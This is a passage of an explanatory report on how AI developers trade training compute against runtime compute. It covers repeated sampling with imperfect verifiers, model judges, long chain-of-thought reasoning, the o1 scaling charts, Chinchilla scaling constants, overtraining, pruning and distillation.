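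In practice it may be best to stop sampling very early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty, and treated compute as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where p is low and most accepted answers are wrong. For example, if 20 tasks had p = 0.1% and the verifier had f = 1%, then after a hundred attempts on each, about 13 tasks would have an accepted answer, and about 12 of those answers would be wrong.

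The best number of attempts isn't small for every model. For some, such as the Code Llama family, the proportion of wrong answers rose slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong answer did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also used short exercises with human-written tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling. The result still affects how to read the 56% on SWE-bench Lite, where the same test suite picked the successful attempt and graded it, so any wrong fix that passed counted as a success. A developer with a new bug rarely has ready-made tests for it.

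Model judges behave differently from tests because they usually rank answers instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse this in a simple mathematical setting where they can calculate the error exactly. A model draws k guesses at a number. A judge scores each guess by how close it is to the judge's own estimate, and the system favours guesses with high scores. If the judge's estimate is close enough to the truth, more guesses always help. If the judge is perfect and the system always picks the highest-scoring guess, the error falls in proportion to 1/k². If the judge's estimate is far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises as k grows.

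In the strict case, where the highest-scored guess is always chosen, the rise happens because one of unlimited guesses will match the judge's scoring almost perfectly. The final answer then reproduces the judge's mistakes, and the model that produced the guesses no longer has any influence. Choosing less strictly, by giving lower-scored guesses some chance as well, limits the damage, and Halder and Pehlevan find a best degree of strictness for a given number of guesses. They saw a similar optimum in the number of samples when small language models answered school mathematics questions and another model judged the answers.

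School mathematics has an answer key, so the researchers could see when extra samples began to hurt. Someone using a model to choose among research plans or essays has no key and wouldn't notice when this happened. Ranking can also do worse than a flawed test. On a single problem, accuracy levels off as the model draws more samples if the test has a fixed false-positive rate, but a poor judge can make accuracy fall.

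### From proof checkers to human experts

Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used verifiers with language models. Eight had a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, which in every case was a proof checker for mathematics. The other twelve used tests, model judges or something similar. The table ranks the main kinds of verifier roughly by how far sampling can go with each, and gives a typical AI research task for each kind. The ranking is a judgement based on the resources each verifier needs and how often it errs, and some tasks will not fit it.

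| Verifier | Cost of a check | Main source of error | Task in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Very low | The formal statement may not say what people meant | Proving a bound on how fast an algorithm learns |
| Unit tests | Low | Inputs that the tests don't cover | Speeding up code without changing its output |
| Experiment | From low to a full training run | Chance, and gains that disappear at larger scale | Trying a change to a model's design or training data |
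| Model judge | About the same as writing an answer | Answers that look right; the same blind spots as the generator | Reviewing proposals or summarising results |
| Human expert | High, and slow | Limited time, differences of opinion | Choosing which question to study |

Some tasks move up the table with a little work to make their answers easier to check. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The translation then becomes the weak point, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Faster code is nearly as easy to check, since a program can compare the old and new outputs and time both versions. But a new version that is wrong only for unusual inputs will pass unless the tests include some of those inputs.

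AI researchers usually test ideas by running experiments, which can take far more compute than generating the ideas. A thousand-token proposal from a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Testing it by training a very small model, with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over 8,000 times as much. Generating another hundred proposals therefore adds little compute compared with testing them. The compute needed for testing matters a great deal for plans to automate AI research.

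The false-positive formula applies to experiments too. Suppose 1% of proposed changes really help and always pass a test run, while useless changes pass 5% of the time by chance. Then only about one in six of the changes that pass really helps. Requiring a second pass from a new random start cuts the false-positive rate to 0.25%, and about four in five of the changes that pass both runs really help. Repetition works here because the error is random. If unit tests give a wrong result, rerunning them usually gives the same one, and a model judge with a fixed bias will tend to repeat its mistake. Repeated small runs also can't show whether an improvement will vanish in a larger model.

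Human experts can't read 10,000 answers, but they can read the ones a cheaper verifier accepts. If p is 0.1%, an expert who checks answers at random reads a thousand on average to find a right one. If a program with a false-positive rate of 1% filters them first, the expert reads about 11. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. A program checks each AI system's solution, and Epoch AI adds an accepted solution to the main count only after a mathematician confirms it.

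### Open problems with a nearly perfect checker

Mathematics in Lean removes most of the difficulty of identifying a right answer, so it shows what difficulties remain when checking is easy and reliable. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 questions from a list of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the 68 for interest and difficulty, and all were unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. According to Epoch AI, each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

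Of the five AI systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none. Astra also had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability in September 2026, a record 170, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A cheaper model could use more tokens within the same $300 budget, but this didn't let any of the weaker systems catch up on these problems. Even a nearly perfect verifier doesn't help if the model doesn't produce a valid proof.

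The zeros are weaker evidence of what larger budgets would do. A model with a 1% chance on each of the 68 problems would score zero about half the time. With a hundred independent attempts at each, it would solve about 43 of them, at a price of up to $30,000 per problem or $2 million for the whole set. A model with a one-in-a-million chance would also score zero, and would almost certainly still solve none after a hundred attempts at each. One attempt per problem isn't enough to distinguish these two models. Astra's lead is only two problems, and the test compares the models at a single level of runtime spending. Calculating an exchange rate between training and runtime compute requires several levels for each model.

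People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68, so at least a quarter of the set was solvable. Because Epoch AI's list includes solutions found with and without AI, the difference between 2 and 17 can't be attributed to higher spending on the same model.

OpenAI had reported a more striking result for Astra before its release. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports the company's claim that Astra solved ten major open problems for about $2,000 in tokens, and that researchers then formalised the proofs in Lean. That is about $200 per problem, less than the Erdős budget. But OpenAI chose which problems to announce, so the $2,000 may leave out failed attempts on others, whereas Bloom fixed his list before the models tried it.

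There is some evidence that weaker models could have got part of the way with enough attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that other models' results on the same problems, even without hints, show that some proofs were within reach before Astra. But those models had a large advantage because someone had already established which problems an AI could solve. A researcher who starts from a list of 652 open problems has to run attempts on all the others as well.

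## Longer reasoning before an answer

In repeated sampling, each attempt starts from scratch and makes no use of earlier ones. A model can instead use its runtime compute on one long attempt, writing out intermediate steps and building on them until it reaches an answer. The written steps are called a chain of thought, and reasoning models get most of their advantage from long ones.

### What the extra tokens do

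A model runs a fixed number of layers in sequence for each token, so it does about the same amount of work per token however hard the question is. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't work out the answer in a single pass. Writing the steps down gets around this limit, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282. It then only has to add those two numbers.

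The model can also recover from mistakes within a chain. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the model learned to correct its errors, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. Unlike the tree search in Hex, this needs no separate program to store positions and decide which to explore next. The model writes that an approach has failed and starts another, with the failed attempt still in its context. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search.

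Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use longer reasoning. In the usual form of this training, the model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program marks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If attempts that include a check are right more often, the model starts to check more, and its reasoning grows for as long as the extra length raises the success rate.

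A model can also learn long reasoning by imitating a few hundred examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on written chains of thought. Training with 128 passes through 400 examples gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher than one pass through 51,200 examples, with the same number of training updates. This fits the idea that earlier training had already supplied much of the ability and the model mainly had to learn how to use it.

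### The o1 charts and their missing numbers

OpenAI's announcement contains two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, though OpenAI left the numbers off them. In each chart the points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to accuracy.

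In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates the slopes from the charts. Over a compute range of almost exactly a factor of 100 on each axis, extra runtime compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. That is 30 points per tenfold increase in runtime compute and about 16 per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A model with a tenth of the reinforcement learning would therefore need about 3.5 times as much runtime compute to keep its score. Ord rounds this to three, and finds that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. He assumes each newer model had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before.

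In the o1 charts, tripling runtime compute makes up for a tenfold cut in reinforcement learning only. The training axis can't mean total training compute, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out, because OpenAI would then have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished first phases. The saving in total training compute depends on how much compute reinforcement learning took relative to the first phase, which the charts don't show. If it took 1% as much, which is roughly Ord's guess for the early reasoning models, cutting it tenfold saves less than 1% of the total and triples runtime compute, an exchange rate of more than 100 to 1. If it took as much as the first phase, as it reportedly did for xAI's Grok 4, the same cut saves 45% of the total, and the rate is about 2 to 1.

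The charts also don't show whether long reasoning does better than brute force. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, observes that brute force by repeated sampling gives much the same straight line between about 20% and 80%. To show an advantage, OpenAI would have had to plot both methods over the same amounts of compute and find a steeper slope or a higher plateau for o1. Ord still guesses that o1 does beat brute force.

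Epoch AI adds that slopes read from a few unlabelled points are weak evidence, and that the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Ord's rule also can't extend back to a model with no reinforcement learning, because such a model hasn't learned to use a chain of thought a hundred times longer. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of runtime compute.

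### A small model with more time against one 14 times larger

A month before OpenAI announced o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) published a numerical comparison of training and runtime compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used PaLM 2-S\*, a Google language model, and 500 test questions from MATH, a set of high school competition problems. They gave the model two ways to use more runtime compute.

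One was revision. Snell and colleagues trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, choosing wrong answers that resembled the right one so that the model would learn to repair mistakes. It could then revise its own answer many times in a row. The other was a search guided by a second model that scores each step of a solution:

1. The model writes several possible first steps.
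2. The scoring model estimates how likely each is to lead to a right answer, and the program keeps the best few.
3. The model writes several continuations of each surviving partial solution, and the program scores them again.
4. This repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. The program then picks the final answer with the highest total score.

To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues had the model answer each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions by success rate into five equal groups. For each group, they then picked the best way to use each compute budget.

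The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters, the same amount of training data, and one attempt per question. A fair comparison has to give the small model the compute it saved in training as well as in use. If N is the small model's parameter count, D the number of training tokens and I the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, a model M times larger uses M(6ND + 2NI) FLOP in total. The small model uses 6ND for training, so it can multiply its own runtime compute by

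k = M + 3(M − 1)D/I.

The allowance is smaller when the model will answer more questions. The table gives k for the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested, with M = 14.

| Lifetime answer tokens per training token | Small model's runtime compute, against one of its own attempts | Against one attempt by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
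| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

With the largest allowance, the small model did better on easy and medium questions and on some of the hard ones. Since it used 18 times more runtime compute to replace 14 times more training, the exchange rate on those questions was about 1.1 or better. With the smallest allowance, which gave it barely more runtime compute than the larger model, the small model still did better on the easiest questions, but the larger model did better on harder ones.

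On the hardest fifth of the questions, neither search nor revision helped much. The small model rarely wrote a promising first step, so the scoring model had few good options to select from, and revisions refined an approach that was wrong from the start. Snell and colleagues conclude that more pre-training is the better use of compute on these questions. The difficulty groups depend on the model, so a stronger model would be able to answer some of the same questions.

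The design favoured the small model in several ways, which makes that model's failure on the hardest questions more convincing. The larger model had no extra runtime compute, and its developer could have used the extra training compute better by adding data as well as parameters. Snell and colleagues also did not count the compute for the 2,048 answers per question.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

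Forecasters often treat the move to reasoning models as equivalent to about ten times more training compute, a figure from Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a test. It used the curve to estimate the training compute needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The result for GPQA Diamond was about 9. Other tests and other pairs of models gave values from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

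The estimate of how much training compute would match the gain from longer reasoning depends heavily on the fitted curve. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*, which covers models from many developers, finds that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI reports scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1. At 12 points per tenfold increase, that gap is equivalent to about 170 times more training compute (2.2 orders of magnitude). Each new GPT model also had better algorithms, which makes scores seem to rise faster with compute. Epoch AI warns that not accounting for this could make its estimate of the equivalent training compute too low.

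Longer answers also contribute to the gain. Epoch AI's second case is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumes is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The newer model generates two to three times as many tokens even with extended thinking off, and turning extended thinking on multiplies that count by another 10 to 20. So a gain worth about 1 OOM of training compute came with 1.3 to 1.8 OOM more tokens per answer.

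Epoch AI divides the gain about evenly between reasoning training and longer thinking. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord objects that part of the gain attributed to training comes from the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes even without extended thinking. He uses the relationship between token count and score to estimate what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored if it had written only as many tokens as the older model.

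| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer chains, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

For MATH, the longer chains had up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord's split is better than an even one for predicting how much compute each answer will use. In another sense it understates the role of training, because the older model hadn't learned to make good use of that many tokens. The 28 points therefore required both the training and the longer chains.

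Some tasks gain almost nothing from longer reasoning. About a tenth of the tests for which Epoch AI could compare pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI found that people didn't prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, for some writing tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these tasks are harder to train on because their answers are harder to check.

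### Reasoning as a search through skills

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, offer a mathematical account of why length helps. In their simplest model, a task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step the AI system picks the right next skill and applies it correctly with combined probability r. If it fails, it has wasted some tokens but keeps all its earlier progress. The probability of finishing within t steps is then the probability of at least m successes in t tries:

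P(t) = Σ (from j = m to t) C(t, j) rʲ(1 − r)ᵗ⁻ʲ

where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the t tries. On average, the task takes m/r steps.

If a task requires five skills and r = 0.2, a system that takes only five steps must succeed at every one, which has a probability of 0.03%. The probability of completing the task rises to 3% with ten steps, 58% with 25 and 98% with 50. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, it forms an S-curve with a fairly straight middle, like the o1 chart. Less training lowers r, and if r halves, the system needs twice as many steps on average. If the system never learned one of the required skills, no number of steps is enough, which is one possible explanation for the results on the hardest questions in the study by Snell and colleagues.

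In the same model, one long chain does much better than several short ones. The next table compares different ways of dividing 50 steps and assumes a perfect verifier that picks out any chain that succeeds.

| How the 50 steps are used | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|
| One chain of 50 | 98% |
| Two chains of 25 | 82% |
| Five chains of 10 | 15% |
| Ten chains of 5 | 0.3% |

The long chain wins because it keeps its partial progress, while each short chain has to find all five skills again.

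Attention changes the comparison because its compute grows with the square of a chain's length. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues consider a branching method in which b copies of the model try each step and a perfect verifier keeps a successful one. When attention takes most of the compute, this method generates √b times more tokens than a single chain for the same FLOP. Because the tokens are split among b copies, there are √b times fewer rounds, but when r is small each round is about b times more likely to succeed. The expected number of successes is therefore √b times higher, and the chance of getting all m of them rises by a factor of about b^(m/2), which is 32 for four branches and five skills. When r is close to 1, the first copy nearly always succeeds and the others waste compute. Under this theory, a single chain is therefore better for easy tasks and branching is better for hard ones.

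### One long chain or several shorter ones

Snell and colleagues found the same pattern. With a budget of 128 answers per question, repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy questions, while a mix of separate attempts and revisions worked better on hard ones. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because Snell and colleagues counted answers and ignored the compute used by attention. Under the simple theory, if attention is ignored, one long chain would be best for hard questions too. They suggest instead that separate attempts try different approaches, while revisions mostly repair the approach already chosen.

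Ellis-Mohr and colleagues address the discrepancy by allowing chains to deteriorate. In their extreme case, a chain that fails at its first step can never recover. If the first step works 20% of the time, one chain succeeds 20% of the time however long it is, while at least one of ten separate chains succeeds 89% of the time. Real chains presumably lie between perfect memory and complete failure. Adjusting the deterioration rate can make the theory fit either result, so a firm prediction would require measuring that rate independently.

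OpenAI's results favour longer chains of reasoning over voting among many answers for mathematics. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with one answer. The same kind of vote raised o1-preview's score from 44.6% to 56.7%, or about 7 points per OOM of runtime compute. For longer reasoning in o1, Ord reads a gain of 30 points per OOM off the chart. Voting is a weak way to choose among answers, though. When OpenAI used a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers from o1, the score reached 93%.

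Parallel attempts can improve the results of long reasoning considerably when the task allows them. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, chosen using tests and a scoring model, whereas submissions picked at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

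Long chains of reasoning take the longest to produce an answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. Splitting a fixed number of tokens among k parallel chains shortens the wait and cuts the attention compute for those tokens by a factor of k. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises existing methods because they optimise compute instead of the performance of the whole system. A user with a deadline may reasonably prefer several short chains even when one long chain would be more accurate with the same compute.

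### When more reasoning stops helping

Reasoning models keep generating tokens when the answer is already obvious, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls overthinking. The extra steps waste compute and sometimes introduce errors that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Snell and colleagues similarly found that their revision model turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones. In training, the model had seen only wrong answers to revise, so it had never learned to leave a right one alone. Choosing among all the answers in the sequence, by vote or with a scoring model, avoided much of this loss. Models trained by reinforcement learning are rewarded for ending on the right answer, so the 38% figure is a poor guide to how often they make this mistake.

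The same revision process can raise accuracy on one question and lower it on another. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability q and spoils a right one with probability s. After many revisions, the share of right answers settles at q/(q + s), wherever it started. If q = 5% and s = 10%, that share is one third, so accuracy rises on a question the model first gets right 10% of the time and falls sharply on one it first gets right 80% of the time.

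Search can also reduce accuracy. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, step-by-step search beat independent sampling on fairly hard questions, but on easy ones its accuracy fell as the compute budget grew. The search found solutions that the scoring model scored too highly, some padded with repetitive steps and others only a step or two long. The most complex version, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the same compute.

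It is harder to show that length itself does harm in ordinary use. Models write more when a problem is difficult, so long chains of reasoning would be wrong more often even if every extra token helped. A fair test has to make the same model answer the same questions at several lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token budgets allow something close to this. On the three mathematics and science tests Ord examined, accuracy was still rising at the longest setting, though reasoning models gain most on tests of this kind.

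### What reasoning-effort settings buy

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons, either through named levels such as low, medium and high or through a token limit. On the MATH questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 28 points from chains up to 30 times longer, or about 19 points per tenfold increase in length. On GPQA Diamond, it gained 15 points from more than ten times as many tokens, or less than 15 points per tenfold increase.

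Effort levels are hardly comparable between models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, on high effort in April 2025, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2, on low effort in December 2025, needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only about a factor of three. Some of the saving comes from training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successor.

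The highest settings can be very poor value. Forethought estimates that the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much runtime compute on the ARC-AGI puzzles as the low setting of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a task an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles, so its higher score isn't due only to the extra compute.

Choosing the effort for each question is more efficient than using one setting for all of them. Snell and colleagues matched the accuracy of independent sampling with up to four times less compute by choosing a method according to each question's difficulty, for example using 64 answers instead of 256. They kept part of this saving when they estimated difficulty with a scoring model instead of an answer key. But the estimate required 2,048 sampled answers per question, which took far more compute than the method saved, so a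 practical version needs to identify hard questions with much less compute.

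## Spending more on training to make each answer cheaper

Repeated sampling and long reasoning save training compute but use more compute per answer. A developer can also make the opposite trade, using more training compute to get the same performance from a model that needs less compute per answer. The most common method is overtraining, in which the developer trains a smaller model on more text than the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule recommends.

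### Why more text can make up for fewer parameters

The rule comes from the team behind Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are penalties for the model's limited size and limited training data. Because these penalties add, a developer can use a smaller model and keep the same loss if training on more data reduces the data penalty by as much as the size penalty grows.

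The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The new fit gives about 20, with E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

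With these values, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. Halving the number of parameters raises the size penalty to 0.104. To keep the same loss, the developer has to lower the data penalty to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as much text. Training compute rises by only about 30%, because each token passes through half as many parameters. Every token the model later writes also takes half the compute.

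To turn the formula into an equal-capability curve, let R be the compute for running the model on one token and T the training compute. Since R = 2N and T = 6ND, N is R/2 and D is T/(3R), so

L = E + A(2/R)^α + B(3R/T)^β

For a fixed T, a smaller R raises the size penalty but leaves compute to train on more tokens, which lowers the data penalty. At the size that minimises training compute, the two effects cancel, so the first small cut in size requires almost no extra training compute. Later cuts require increasingly more.

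Villalobos and Atkinson calculate from the 2022 constants that training more can reduce runtime compute by at most about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), which takes about 1.2 OOM more training compute. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated this tradeoff with the corrected constants. In the table, size, tokens and compute are multiples of their values at the training-optimal point. The last column follows from the first two if the training-optimal point is 20 tokens per parameter.

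| Model size | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.59 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.66 | 590 |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | 4.62 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 77 | 15.4 | 7,700 |

A model a fifth of the optimal size saves 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute at runtime but needs 1.2 OOM more for training, which agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. A model half the optimal size is a much better trade, saving 0.3 OOM at runtime for 0.1 OOM more training. Villalobos and Atkinson also illustrate overtraining with a model that saves 1 OOM at runtime for 2 OOM more training, but under the corrected constants no amount of extra training can achieve that saving.

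### How small the model can get

Unlimited text would remove the data penalty but not the size penalty. For the loss to stay the same, the size penalty can grow only until it equals the sum of the two penalties at the training-optimal point. The smallest model that could reach that loss is therefore a fraction (β/(α + β))^(1/α) of the optimal size, which is about 10% with the original constants and 15% with the corrected ones. With the corrected constants, overtraining can save at most a little over 0.8 OOM of runtime compute, and getting close to that limit takes enormous amounts of training compute. Educating Silicon calculates that a model at 15% of the optimal size would need almost 600,000 times as much training compute.

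The practical limit comes much sooner. Using the original constants, de Vries's *Go smol or go home* puts the critical model size at about 30% of the optimal size, where training compute has doubled. With the corrected constants, training compute at that size is 2.7 times what it is at the optimal size. De Vries describes this as a region of diminishing returns, but a developer who needs the cheapest possible model might reasonably go further.

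In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested extreme overtraining. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling, and they conclude that they have no evidence for a critical size. But falling loss doesn't rule one out, because a model can keep improving for a very long time and still never match one ten times larger. The corrected Chinchilla formula sets a floor on loss for every model size, yet it predicts that a 150-million-parameter model would still lower its loss by about 0.1 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla takes the experiment to mean that models can be shrunk until they train on 10,000 tokens per parameter with no effect on loss, which it didn't show.

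Sardana and colleagues also found that a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimates the benefit of training on more text, so the bottom rows of the table are probably optimistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice about where the optimum lies, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grows.

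De Vries warns that models with equal loss may not have equal ability. In experiments by Sardana and colleagues, loss predicted the average score on a broad set of tests very well, which is reassuring for small models on ordinary questions. But rare skills may suffer more than the average. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that below a certain size a model can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity.

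### How far developers have gone

Overtraining reduces total compute only if people use the model enough. In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would cut total compute by 17%. The developer has to choose the size before training, so the saving depends on how well they forecast demand.

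Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how providers, overwhelmed with users after ChatGPT launched, stopped choosing model sizes that minimised training compute alone. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and a Llama 3 of the same size on 15 trillion, so training compute rose 7.5-fold while compute per token stayed the same.

Llama 3 8B went further, to about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the corrected formula, it is roughly a quarter the size of the training-optimal model with the same loss and took about five times the training compute. Educating Silicon puts such models at about a fifth of the size and 10 to 15 times the compute, but it looks up their tokens per parameter in the column for total tokens. Because the floor is 15%, the formula does not allow the size to be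 halved again.

In 2026, Ruiloba Portilla measured the trend across many models by dividing each model's parameter count by the count that would be optimal for its training compute. The ratio fell to 0.58 times its previous value each year, halving about every 15 months. For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation includes only the parameters that are active for one token. Part of the decline may therefore come from the switch to these models, which Hoffmann and colleagues didn't use to fit their formula.

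### Pruning a trained network

With pruning, the developer trains a full-size network and then removes parameters from it. Villalobos and Atkinson studied a version called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. The developer trains the network as usual.
2. A program finds the parameters closest to zero, often 20% of those remaining, and sets them to exactly zero.
3. The program resets the surviving parameters to the values they had before training.
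4. The developer trains the thinned network again and returns to step 2, for up to about 20 rounds.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining parameters, ten rounds leave about 11% of the original number. Each training run takes less compute than the last because it has fewer parameters to train. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which never exceeds five times the original training compute. Thinning a network to 10% of its parameters takes about 4.5 times the original training compute, or 0.65 OOM more, and in principle saves 1 OOM at runtime.

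In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) pruned image-recognition networks of many sizes and found a formula that predicts their error from depth, width and the share of parameters left after pruning. Using these data, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that at the largest scale tested, pruning saved about 1 OOM of runtime compute for about 0.7 OOM more training compute, with no loss of performance. Smaller networks gained less.

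A trade that saves more compute than it uses would be much better than overtraining, but Villalobos and Atkinson don't expect to see one for harder tasks or for models that generate text. They suspect that the largest image networks were overfitting, with enough spare parameters to memorise their training pictures. Removing parameters from such a network does little harm and may even help. The Chinchilla models were trained on only part of their text collection, so they had much less chance to memorise it. An overtrained model probably has even fewer spare parameters, and Villalobos and Atkinson doubt that a developer could combine the savings from pruning and overtraining.

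Hardware can also limit the savings from this kind of pruning. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as unstructured, which means that the zeros can fall anywhere in the network. Chips normally multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included, so scattered zeros save compute only if the chip or its software can skip them.

### Distillation, and how AlphaGo Zero repeated it

Overtraining and pruning reduce the compute needed for each token. Distillation can also reduce the number of tokens or attempts per answer. In distillation, a system that uses a lot of compute per answer, such as a large model or a small one that reasons at length, produces answers, and the developer trains a model that uses less compute to give those answers directly.

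Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. A verifier keeps one correct answer per problem, and the developer trains the same model to write a 500-token version without the long reasoning. Generating the attempts takes 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 4% of Chinchilla's training compute. If the short answers were as good as the long ones, each would save 9,500 tokens, and after about 17 million answers the total saving would equal the compute used to generate the attempts. In practice, the short answers are usually somewhat worse, and the new model will do worse on problems unlike those it was trained on.

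A developer can then repeat the process with the improved model. If it reasons at length, it may solve problems that the original couldn't, and those solutions become the next set of training data. In each round, the developer amplifies the model with extra runtime compute and then distils the result.

AlphaGo Zero was the first clear success of this loop. Ord describes how it started from a network with random parameters that knew only the rules:

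1. Two copies of the program played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a tree search ran the network thousands of times and so chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next 25,000 games.

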